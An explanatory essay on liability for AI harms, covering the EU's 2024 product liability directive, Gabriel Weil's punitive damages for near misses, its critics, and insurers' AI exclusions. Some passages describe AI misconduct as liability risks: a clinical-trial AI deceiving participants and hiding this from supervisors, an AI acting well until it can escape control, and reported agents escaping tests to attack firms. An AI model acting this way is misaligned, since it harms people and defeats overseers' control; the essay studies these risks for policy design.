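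A victim can also sue the maker of a defective component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative as well, which helps when a foreign developer cannot practically be sued. A distributor becomes liable only if it fails to name a responsible company in the EU within a month of her request.

The directive's list of liable parties does not include ordinary deployers. A deployer counts as a manufacturer only if it built the system for its own use, put its own name on it or substantially modified it. This reverses Parliament's plan, which started with the operator. A business that runs too many copies of somebody else's agent, or lets the agent spend too much, is not liable under the directive, although national negligence law may still apply. The developer is liable for the full damages caused by a defect, even if a deployer's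 carelessness contributed to the accident.

The directive does not cap liability, and neither contracts nor national laws may do so. It does not require insurance either, so a small developer can still risk causing harm it could never pay for, as Texas oil companies could before the bond rule. If the liable firms have no money, a member state may compensate victims through a special scheme, preferably without public funds. By December 2030 the Commission must review the directive, including whether firms can buy insurance against these claims.

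### Proving a defect

Product liability, though often called strict, does not cover all the harm a product causes. The victim must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider, among other things, the product's ability to keep learning and the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products people will use with it.

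The rules give victims considerable help in proving their claims. Once a claimant has shown that her case is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. It can also make the defendant present technical material in a form she can understand. The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product violated a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

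If she proves a defect, and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. When a case's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only needs to show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the damage. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works internally. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

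### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not what the manufacturer itself knew. For software, the relevant period lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, so a developer cannot rely on what experts knew on the day of release.

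The defence has the same weakness as the foreseeability test in the Flash Crash example, since it excuses firms for the dangers that are hardest to predict. It may also discourage research, because a developer that studies how its agents behave among other firms' agents and publishes the findings could deprive itself and its competitors of the defence.

The recitals partly address this problem. According to them, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. A court could reason that the developer of a learning system knew the system might behave unexpectedly, even if nobody could have predicted exactly how. Another court might ask whether anyone could have discovered the particular fault. Developers cannot be sure which approach will prevail until cases reach the higher courts.

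Member states may also keep existing laws that exclude the defence, or remove it for specific types of product if they can justify this in the public interest. A country could therefore make developers of AI agents liable for undiscoverable defects without a new EU law.

### Two agents and a burst pipe

Suppose firm A manages an apartment building and has built an AI agent to run the heating. Firm B supplies the electricity and has built an agent that limits how much power the heating can draw when the grid is short of power. Both agents go into use in 2027. During a cold week, B's agent detects that the building is using little power, infers that most residents are away, and lowers the limit. A's agent treats the lower limit as a request to save energy and turns the heating down, so the building uses even less. After two nights of this, the pipes freeze and burst. The owner of one apartment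 suffers €30,000 of damage and pays €2,000 for a hotel.

Each firm built its agent for its own use, so both count as manufacturers. The case against A is strong, because people can expect a heating system to keep pipes from freezing in an ordinary cold week. The case against B depends on whether B could reasonably have foreseen that a heating agent would react this way to the limits B's agent set. B probably could, since its agent's job was to set limits for heating systems. If the firms' records are too complicated for the owner to prove a defect in B's agent, she can ask the court to presume one if she shows that a defect is likely.

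If both agents were defective, the firms are jointly and severally liable, and she can collect the whole €32,000 from either. The hotel bill counts because it resulted from damage to her property. If only A's agent was defective, A still owes her the full sum, even though B's agent contributed. A firm whose agent was safe enough owes nothing, so the directive has some of negligence's advantage when many parties contribute to a loss. It also has negligence's drawback, because the court has to judge how safe each agent should have been when interacting with the other.

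Her claim fails if both agents were as safe as the public could expect and nobody could reasonably have foreseen how they would combine. The presumptions make a defect easier to prove, but they don't help her once the firms have shown that there was none. The firms would struggle to use the defence for undiscoverable defects here, because simply testing the two agents together in cold weather would have exposed the problem. That defence would be more likely to succeed if the heating had failed only because thousands of buildings' agents were reacting to one another in a way that no known test could reveal. The directive is therefore least reliable for the interaction harms that are hardest to predict.

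Suppose instead that nothing freezes, but the two agents respond to each other by buying electricity at the most expensive hours, adding €2,000 to the owner's bill. She cannot recover this under the directive because it is a purely financial loss, although she could recover €2,000 spent on a hotel after a flood. She may have a claim under her contract with one of the firms or under national tort law. French courts are generally more willing than German ones to compensate purely financial losses.

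In either case, a company that runs a shop on the ground floor could not claim under the directive for stock ruined by the flood, because the directive compensates only natural persons. It also excludes property that people use exclusively for work. The earlier proposals would have treated the company better. The table assumes that heating agents would not have been on Parliament's high-risk list.

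| Loss | Parliament's 2020 plan | Commission's 2022 draft | 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to the flat | Operators pay unless they disprove fault | Firms pay if the owner proves fault, with some help on causation | Makers of defective agents pay, however careful they were |
| The shop's ruined stock | Same as for the flat | Same as for the flat | Nothing |
| A higher electricity bill | Probably nothing | Compensation only if national law allows it | Nothing |

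These exclusions matter for AI agents that trade, negotiate or place orders for businesses, because most of the harm they could cause is financial. Someone who sold shares at the bottom of the Flash Crash would have had no claim under the directive, even if every trading program involved had been defective.

### When the new rules take effect

Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and not all of them will be ready. Austria's government took comments on a draft until 12 November but had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. In Germany, Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, told readers to expect the new rules for apps, software and AI systems to apply from 9 December.

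If a country misses the deadline for putting an EU directive into national law, victims there can't sue a private party under the directive itself, because a directive binds governments. An Austrian victim would have to rely on the older national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as the national law's wording allows.

The 1985 rules also continue to cover products that were on the market before the change, so much of the AI software now in use will stay under the old law for a while. However, a substantially modified product counts as a new one, and the modification can come from an update or from an AI system's own continued learning. An agent released in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules.

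The EU has never intended liability to replace regulation that applies before harm occurs. Its AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets safety duties for others. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. A separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, has imposed new reporting duties on makers of digital products since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026).

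Delaying a safety rule also weakens liability. A victim who can show that a product violated a mandatory rule meant to protect her doesn't have to prove separately that it was defective. Until the rule applies, she has to prove the defect another way.

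## Gabriel Weil's proposal to charge for disasters no one could pay for

Every scheme so far works only if someone can sue after the harm, someone can pay, and a court still exists to make them pay. In some of the disasters people fear from AI, at least one of these conditions would fail. If an AI system helped terrorists release a virus that killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt the developer and use up any insurance it could have bought. A worse disaster might stop the courts from working, and human extinction would leave nobody alive to bring a lawsuit.

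A developer that cares only about money has no reason to prevent a loss it will never pay for. In the formula c(x) + p(x)D, D is what the firm pays. For a disaster that ends the legal system, D is zero, so making the disaster less likely saves the firm nothing. Compulsory insurance worked for small Texas oil companies because insurers could pay what the companies could not, but no insurer could pay for a disaster like this.

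Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gave an example in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. A system has a 50% chance of earning its developer $100 billion, an expected gain of $50 billion, and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. If each of eight billion lives is worth $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, the expected loss of life comes to $80 billion. The developer's managers would die too, but their deaths are a tiny part of that loss. In almost every American state, relatives can sue for what they lost when someone died, but nobody can sue for what the dead person lost, so the law, read literally, would award no damages for a quick and painless extinction.

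### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes collecting damages before a disaster happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests the harm could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the disaster that didn't happen.

Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. Some participants fall ill and sue. The system's conduct shows that it will break rules to reach its goal. It was only running a drug trial when it did so, but the people who deployed it could not have been sure that its failure would be so limited.

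This only works if victims can win the smaller case, which Weil thinks is too hard under negligence. A plaintiff has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented her injury, and there may not be one if nobody knows how to make the system safe. Courts also rarely ask whether the activity itself was worth the risk, as with Shavell's taxi rides, so she could not simply argue that the developer should never have released the system.

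Weil would make developers strictly liable by having courts treat training and deploying unpredictable AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. To qualify, an activity must be uncommon and create "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes reasonable care, according to the legal test he quotes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the paper.

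The law would also require developers to carry more insurance for systems with more dangerous capabilities. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a system could do. The developer could release the system only if it could afford insurance for that amount, or if investors put up the money instead. As in Trout's proposal, the premium would restrain developers that underestimate the danger.

Weil told AXRP that insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, though his paper had treated losses of up to $1 trillion as insurable. He would start with a low limit on the losses that count as insurable and raise it for any developer that could prove it had more cover. Trout's estimate that the market will fail to supply AI catastrophe cover above about $500 million suggests that the starting limit should be very low.

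### The formula

Weil gives a formula for the punitive damages owed to each plaintiff in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large for anyone to pay for, given what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or deployed the system. CP is the plaintiff's own loss, and CT is the total expected harm from accidents small enough to pay for. EP and EA are elasticities, which measure how far precautions against small accidents also prevent the disasters. EP is the elasticity for the plaintiff's kind of accident, and EA is the average for all the small accidents the system might cause.

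Suppose that deploying a system carries a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that does $10 million of harm to one plaintiff. It also carries a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a disaster that does $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm from the disaster, N, is $10 million. The expected harm from the accident, CT, is 1% of $10 million, or $100,000. If this is the only kind of small accident, EP equals EA and the last fraction is 1. The formula then gives

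S = $10 million × ($10 million / $100,000) = $1 billion

Dividing the $10 million of expected harm from the disaster by the 1 in 100 chance of the accident gives the same $1 billion. The developer faces a 1% chance of paying that amount, so its expected payment is $10 million, which equals the expected harm it would otherwise have ignored. Courts would use the same reasoning if they doubled damages because only half of victims sue.

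Weil does not apply the division consistently. He defines CT as expected harm, but then says to estimate it by adding up the harm the system has actually done. If CT is the actual $10 million, the award in the example falls to $10 million and the developer's expected payment to $100,000, a hundredth of what it should be. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he puts numbers on the clinical trial. A hundred participants lose $100,000 each, and the deployment carried a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. He would charge the developer $2 billion, or $20 million per participant. That equals the full expected harm, but the developer pays it only if the trial goes wrong and the participants sue. If the chance of that was 10%, the award would have to be $20 billion for the expected payment to equal the expected harm.

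### When preventing the small accident doesn't prevent the disaster

If precautions that halve the risk of the small accident also halve the risk of the disaster, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce the risk of the disaster by only 10%, it is 0.2. If the average elasticity is 1, a plaintiff whose accident has an elasticity of 0.2 would receive a fifth of the usual punitive damages, or $200 million instead of $1 billion in the example.

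The elasticities don't reduce the developer's total bill, because they compare each accident with the average. Suppose the system can cause two kinds of accident, each with a 1 in 100 chance of doing $10 million of harm, and N is still $10 million.

| Accident | Elasticity | Punitive damages if it happens | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving trial participants | 1 | $833 million | $8.33 million |
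| Miscalculating a dose | 0.2 | $167 million | $1.67 million |

The two expected payments still total $10 million. But halving the chance of deception now saves the developer five times as much as halving the chance of a wrong dose, and it also reduces the risk of the disaster five times as much.

This matters because a developer might train its system to avoid the accidents that get it sued without reducing the larger danger. Weil accepts that this could happen, and for that reason wants courts to give the elasticities a lot of weight. If juries could measure N accurately, the formula would also remove the savings in punitive damages from doing this. A developer that cut the chance of the accident from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, without making the disaster less likely, would owe $10 billion instead of $1 billion if the accident happened, so its expected payment would stay at $10 million. It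 could lower that payment only by eliminating small accidents, or by making them so rare that the award would be more than it could pay.

### How many small accidents there must be

The proposal therefore depends on near misses being much more common than disasters. Weil's rule of thumb in *Your AI Breaks It?* is that if there are 1,000 near misses for every disaster, punitive damages can cover disasters up to 1,000 times larger than the most anyone can insure. With only ten near misses per disaster, punitive damages probably won't make developers guard against the most extreme risks.

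Under this rule, even many near misses would not be enough to charge a developer for the full risk of extinction. The worked example has 10,000 accidents for every disaster. If a developer can pay at most $10 billion per accident, punitive damages could cover a disaster of up to $100 trillion, well above the example's $10 trillion loss. Extinction, at $10 million per life, would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, which is 800 times that limit. If the chance of extinction were one in a million, the chance of an accident would be 1%, and the award after an accident would have to be $8 trillion to cover the expected loss of $80 billion. A developer that could pay only $10 billion would expect to pay $100 million. The proposal is therefore much better suited to disasters that would bankrupt a company than to those that would end civilisation.

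Near misses may also never happen. An AI system that wanted to escape human control, and understood its situation well enough, might behave perfectly until it could succeed. Weil expects some systems to try too early and fail, or to care about a goal so narrow that they don't mind being caught. He also thinks a developer can't know in advance which kind of system it has, and points out that the threat of lawsuits works as long as developers expect them. But he concedes that if developers and insurers become confident that near misses are rare, they'll take too much risk. In that case, he suggests requiring government approval before release, much as the Food and Drug Administration does for new drugs.

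Harm from interacting systems makes the proposal harder to apply. Under the formula, a court charges one defendant for the risk its own conduct created. If agents from three firms together cause an accident that could have become a disaster, N depends on all three, and the court must decide how much of it to charge each firm. Dividing N into shares would bring back the problem of the three deployers, each of whom paid too little to make the precaution worthwhile. Joint and several liability would give victims more defendants to collect from, but Weil estimates that it would increase the largest harm that could be paid for by less than a factor of ten.

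### Whether liability should come first or fill gaps

The best-known disagreement with Weil is over how much governments should rely on liability. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argue that liability should fill the gap until proper regulation exists, and then support that regulation. They see advantages in tort law because courts can judge each case once the facts are known, and companies may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. But if they had to choose between liability and regulation, they would probably choose regulation.

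Their main reason is the objection that opened this section. They add that judges sometimes limit liability for enormous losses because imposing it seems unfair. Cases can take years or decades, and most settle without a ruling that other developers could learn from. They also worry about the winner's curse, because the threat of damages restrains the most overconfident companies least.

Weil replied that liability should be the centrepiece of AI policy, with other tools used where liability falls short. For very large harms, he proposes punitive damages. Legislation could set the rules in advance, so developers wouldn't have to wait for courts, and compulsory insurance would restrain overconfident developers. He rejects the liability cap that protects nuclear operators, because regulators know how to make reactors safe but nobody knows how to make advanced AI safe. He argues that a regulator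 can require precautions that already exist, while a developer that expects to pay for its risks has a reason to invent new ones.

The last argument is Weil's best, and it fits what Shavell found about precautions that courts can't observe. It is less clear that this argument justifies making liability the main policy. Van der Merwe and colleagues want regulators to require precautions such as tests for dangerous capabilities, which are useful even if nobody yet knows how to make a system fully safe. Weil's own plan also needs a regulator to estimate the worst harm each system could do before its developer can buy the right amount of insurance. He calls this "a bit of a hybrid". A developer that couldn't get insurance couldn't deploy, so the requirement would work much like a licence.

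Van der Merwe and colleagues also disagree with Weil about strict liability. They worry that it could stop useful work, because AI benefits people who never pay the developer. Weil would rather reward those benefits with grants and prizes than excuse developers from paying for harm. This is sound in principle, but it requires another difficult forecast, because governments would have to work out which AI projects benefit people who don't pay for them, and by how much.

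### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), extends the criticism with the example of a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% risk of disaster, but one disaster would cost $1 trillion and the other $5 trillion, and the more dangerous release is more profitable. Under strict liability the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more dangerous release. Under negligence, a jury might find that the developer took reasonable care if it chose the safer release, which would save the company.

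Punitive damages for near misses would also differ between the two releases, which have expected harms of $10 billion and $50 billion. If each release had an even chance of causing a smaller accident first, the developer would owe $20 billion after an accident from the first or $100 billion after one from the second. A company worth several hundred billion dollars could pay either amount. Ramakrishnan's point still holds if a near miss is unlikely.

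Ramakrishnan also argues that any liability discourages developers from studying their own risks, because plaintiffs can use what they find. This is a serious problem for Weil's formula, because an internal memo that put the chance of a disaster at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000,000 could multiply the punitive damages by a hundred. Weil would also count risks the developer should have known about, which helps, but plaintiffs can more easily prove that a company wrote a memo than that it should have discovered a danger nobody looked for. Ramakrishnan concludes that government officials or neutral experts need the power to make sure developers investigate.

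A large award could even make a developer more reckless. A company that expects a lawsuit to bankrupt it has little left to lose, so it may gamble on a risky new system that could earn enough to save it. Awards of billions of dollars for disasters that never happened would put more companies in that position.

Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about negligence law. In a July 2026 manuscript, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, Weil argues that it can't deal with behaviour that nobody knows how to predict or prevent, because a court has no precaution to demand. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a system can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court has said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan adds that he has found no AI developer that has defended a case by arguing that its model's dangerous behaviour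 was impossible to prevent. He is probably right that juries would dislike that defence. It is harder to say whether they would blame a developer for releasing the kind of model Weil's formula is designed for, one that does a great deal of good and carries a small risk of disaster.

### What a jury would have to estimate

Weil's formula requires a jury to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, although liability was supposed to spare the state from forecasting. He suggests that experts test a system for each way it might cause a disaster, estimating the chance that it could do so and the chance that it would if it could. A 1% chance that a system can design a deadly virus, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that it would help someone do it, give a combined risk of one in a million. The sum of the risks the experts identify is a minimum, since they may have missed some.

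Weil answers that every policy on AI risk needs some estimate of how large the risk is. A jury has less to find out than a regulator, who must also know which precautions work. The jury also decides later, after a real failure has revealed something about the system. But this last advantage is limited, because his paper says that experts should not change their estimates in light of the accident. The jury must judge the risk as it looked when the developer made its decision, though the accident can still show what the developer should have noticed.

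He also argues that juries needn't be accurate, as long as they aren't biased in one direction. But with such small probabilities, ordinary disagreement among juries can raise the average award. Suppose the true risk in the worked example is 1 in 1,000,000, and half of juries overestimate it tenfold while half underestimate it tenfold. Half would award $10 billion and half $100 million, for an average of about $5 billion, five times the correct $1 billion. Caps on awards or a fixed schedule would reduce this excess, but somebody would have to choose the numbers in advance.

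Existing American law is a more immediate obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which is harder to prove than negligence. The Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits how far punitive damages can exceed the victim's loss. The $1 billion award is 100 times the plaintiff's loss, and the awards in Weil's clinical trial are 200 times each participant's loss. Weil doesn't expect judges to change these rules on their own. He notes that they have not adopted Polinsky and Shavell's less radical argument that punitive damages should make up for the chance that an injurer isn't sued.

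A legislature could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, and a clear statute might ease the constitutional problem by giving developers fair warning. But Weil told AXRP that laws that make suing easier almost never pass. He wants the plan ready in case a frightening incident changes that.

Parts of Weil's proposal have found support. *Insuring Emerging Risks* (2025), a report on American insurance and AI, recommends strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for some uses and wider punitive damages for uninsurable catastrophes. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a model bill in July that would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable and cancel contracts that shift the cost to others. Weil argued against a ten-year federal ban on state AI rules in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025). He was still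 defending all three parts of his plan in February 2026, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

Another approach is to increase the money available to pay victims, as in Friedman's plan to make developers jointly liable. A similar proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would set each developer's share according to its risk, estimated from its computing power and AI revenue, much as American banks pay for deposit insurance. Sharing liability would help victims of a disaster too large for one company to pay for, but not if it were too large for the whole industry.

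### Robin Hanson's checklist

The economist Robin Hanson had already suggested punitive damages for near misses in a short blog post, *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for an AI system that improves itself so quickly that nobody can stop it. Hanson doubts that this will happen soon, and wanted a policy that would help a lot if the danger is real and cost little if it is not. His developers would also be strictly liable and carry insurance, but juries would not have to estimate any probabilities. They would calculate damages as

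D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the victims' harm, and M and F are numbers that lawmakers would choose. N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. Seven of the signs are things the AI may have been doing: improving itself, acting as an agent, working across a wide range of tasks, deceiving people on purpose, changing its values greatly, fighting its owners for control, and stealing property. The eighth is that its owners monitored it negligently.

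Suppose lawmakers set M at $10 million and F at 3, and an accident does $10 million of harm. With no warning signs, the developer owes $20 million. With three, it owes $540 million, and with all eight, about $131 billion. The clinical trial would probably have at least two warning signs, because the AI acted as an agent and deceived people, so the developer would owe $180 million or more.

Hanson wanted to leave judges and juries little discretion. Weil objects that the formula is arbitrary, that it gives every sign the same weight, and that many of the signs are matters of degree. Even so, a jury can decide whether a system deceived people much more easily than whether a risk was one in a million or one in ten million. To write the list, lawmakers would still have to predict what a disaster would look like. The list also describes a single AI system going wrong. A crash caused by many ordinary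 trading programs might not match any of the signs, even if it came close to disaster.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is well known for arguing that such an AI would kill everyone, said he could see the plan helping if every country enforced it. A reply on the forum LessWrong, also called *Foom Liability*, argues that requiring the most ambitious developers to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage would be better than pausing AI research, because whoever had to pay would study the risks carefully.

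### Whether strict liability is fair to developers

Some people who worry about AI disasters oppose strict liability. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should…*, calls it unfair to make developers pay for harm however careful they were, when nobody can guarantee how a model will behave. It also rejects the comparison with dynamite and tigers, because everyone agrees that those are dangerous and people have already seen the damage they do, while experts disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

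The essay argues for negligence with the burden of proof reversed, rather than strict liability. A developer would pay unless it proved it had taken enough care. The essay gives strict liability less than a 15% chance of becoming law, citing the European Commission's decision to propose fault-based rules instead. The Commission has since withdrawn that proposal, so fault-based rules may not be much easier to pass.

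Weil replied that the essay had misdescribed his position. He accepts that treating software development as abnormally dangerous would be a big step for the courts, but thinks the reasons for having that category apply to it. Readers of the essay made a better argument, based on fairness. When a careful developer's system injures a stranger, somebody has to bear the loss, and the stranger did not choose the risk or profit from it. One reader added that for small and medium losses, proving fault costs so much that developers would escape liability. Reversing the burden of proof would help with that, but courts would still have to decide how much care was enough.

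### Court orders that stop an activity in advance

Besides awarding money, courts can issue an injunction, an order to stop doing something, before any harm has happened. Judges usually grant one only when money would not repair the harm, so in principle it is the obvious remedy for an irreparable loss. It also works against a company with no assets, which can still obey an order to switch off a system.

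In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Supreme Court of Illinois upheld an order to close a chemical-waste site and remove the waste, although the company had state permits and nobody had yet been hurt. Experts had testified that the chemicals were likely to escape and could explode. One judge added that courts should require a lower probability of harm to issue such an order when the harm would be severe.

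American courts usually require more than that. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who wants a temporary order before trial must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. Also in 2008, two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that they feared might destroy the Earth. An appeals court held in 2010 that a speculative fear did not give them the right to sue. A one-in-a-million risk from an AI system would probably fail the same test, even if the expected harm was enormous.

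A judge who relaxed the test would have to make the forecast that liability was meant to avoid, often with less expert help than a regulator has. An injunction is also cruder than damages. A developer that expects to pay $10 million in damages can still go ahead with a system worth $1 billion, but an order to stop would eliminate the whole benefit. A judge could reduce that loss by allowing the system to run under conditions, such as human approval of its riskier actions.

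Injunctions look more useful after a near miss. The victims of the clinical trial could ask for an order to withdraw the system as well as damages. The court would then have evidence of deception from a real case, and further harm might well be likely enough to meet the usual test for an injunction. Weil assumes that a developer would withdraw such a system anyway, and an order would make sure of it. But no court could recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded, and an order against one developer would not bind its competitors, even if their systems had the same flaw.

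## Insurers' treatment of AI risk since 2025

Weil would require developers to buy enough insurance before releasing a dangerous system, and Trout also wants insurers to judge the risk. Under either plan, insurers would have to make the forecast that a government agency could not. Since 2025, many large American insurers have prepared to exclude AI risks from their ordinary policies, while a few specialists have started to sell cover for them.

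### How an insurer prices a risk

Insurers usually price a risk by counting past claims. If 10,000 similar delivery vans have 500 accidents a year, at an average cost of $8,000, expected claims are $400 per van. According to Trout, insurers typically aim to pay out 40% to 60% of their premiums in claims, so the premium would be roughly $670 to $1,000. The insurer can calculate this without knowing why vans crash, but it needs many similar vans and a future that resembles the past.

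An insurer with few past claims to count can instead model the causes of a loss, as some do for hurricanes, epidemics and terrorist attacks. Suppose criminals try 200 times a year to trick an AI agent that pays invoices, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds in tests, and the agent can spend at most $50,000 per payment. The expected loss is $10,000 a year. A spending limit of $10,000 would cut that to $2,000, so the insurer could offer a discount for the lower limit before anyone had made a claim. Such models cost more to build, and they fail if the estimates are wrong or the modeller has missed a cause.

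Insurers can also demand precautions. Cyber insurers, which cover losses from hacking and data breaches, often require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login. Some insurers monitor their customers. In a study of American car insurance that Trout cites, safer drivers were more likely to accept monitoring in return for a possible discount, and those who accepted then became 30% safer.

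An insurer can protect itself without making anyone safer. It can exclude a type of loss from the policy, or pass on part of a large loss by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. The customer is still liable for harm the policy excludes, so a rich firm that loses its cover has more reason to be careful. If a firm has few assets, its victims lose the money the insurer would have paid, and the firm loses any discount for taking care.

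### Exclusions since 2025

Most business insurance policies written before generative AI don't mention AI, so they may cover the harm it does, which insurers call "silent" cover. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes an industry study which found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be silent. The study came from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which employs Trout and sells specialist AI policies, so it has an interest in the finding. The figure is plausible, though, because the specialist market is still tiny.

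In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that the insurer W.R. Berkley had proposed an exclusion for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Gregory Allen objects to this wording in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (September 2026), a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS. He argues that a defendant could lose its cover if the plaintiff merely mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

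The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. They apply to general liability policies, the basic cover that businesses buy against claims by outsiders. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes what they contain.

| ISO form | Harm from generative AI that it excludes |
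|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from a firm's products or completed work |

*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that ISO's definition of generative AI includes any system that has learned from data and can create "content or responses". Lyons worries about a camera system on a production line that passes thousands of faulty parts before anyone notices. A court might have to decide whether passing a part counts as creating a response.

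More than 60 insurance groups filed AI exclusions with state regulators in 2026, and CSIS names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG among those seeking them. By April, regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests, according to the news site The Information. Approval allows insurers to use the exclusions but doesn't require them to, and AIG has said it has no current plans to do so. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler in July that nobody would know how widely insurers were using the exclusions until customers renewed their policies.

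ISO's parent company, Verisk, confirmed the same month that it was working on exclusions for AI agents. In August, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reported that the insurers MSIG, QBE and Beazley had begun reviewing their cyber policies after several developers disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and attacked other companies. It was unclear, for example, whether an AI agent fits the usual definition of an attacker. In October John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

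It is hard to tell how much cover is left. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, checked 14 kinds of AI risk against eight types of business insurance and marked 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. This count exaggerates the gap, because a firm needs only one policy to cover each risk. An employment policy can cover claims over a biased hiring tool even if the firm's cyber policy doesn't. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and sorted the threats into those that insurers expressly cover, those under silent cover, those that insurers now exclude, and those that private insurance normally can't cover.

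### What specialist insurers will cover

The oldest specialist policy, Munich Re's aiSure, dates from 2018. It pays if an AI system performs below a level that the insurer and customer agreed on. Armilla AI covers errors and regulatory violations up to $25 million per customer. Testudo, which launched its policy in January 2026, covers lawsuits over generative AI.

AIUC comes closest to what the argument for liability requires. It launched publicly in July 2025 with a plan to insure AI agents and certify their safety (Fortune, 2025). It now offers up to $50 million in coverage per customer, but only to firms that meet its safety standard, AIUC-1. Outside testers check every quarter that firms meet the standard.

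These limits are low for the companies that build the models. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case. Developers pass much of the remaining risk to deployers. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard contract caps its liability to a business customer at the last twelve months of fees, except for intellectual property claims, and that other developers offer similar terms. An injured stranger could still sue the developer, having signed no such contract, but a deployer that has paid the stranger may recover very little from the developer.

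Companies that deploy someone else's model are the hardest to insure, because neither they nor the insurer can inspect it. AXA XL's 2024 extension to its cyber policy covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that only use a service such as ChatGPT.

In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey say they think the market will outgrow these problems. They point out that some policies already cover AI risks without mentioning them, and that cyber insurance also began with a few small policies. They may well be right that the market will grow, but insurers could sell a lot of AI cover without making AI safer.

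### A thousand policies and one shared fault

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies that pay $1 million each, and every customer has a 1% chance of a claim in any year. If the customers' failures are independent, the insurer will usually pay around ten claims a year, and the chance of more than 20 is only about 0.15%. Now suppose that all the customers run the same AI model, and the 1% is the chance of a fault that makes every copy fail. Each year, the insurer then has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion.

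| | Independent failures | Everyone fails together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Chance of a year without claims | About 1 in 23,000 | 99% |
| Money needed for a bad year | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Premium per policy, before expenses | About $10,700 | About $83,300 |

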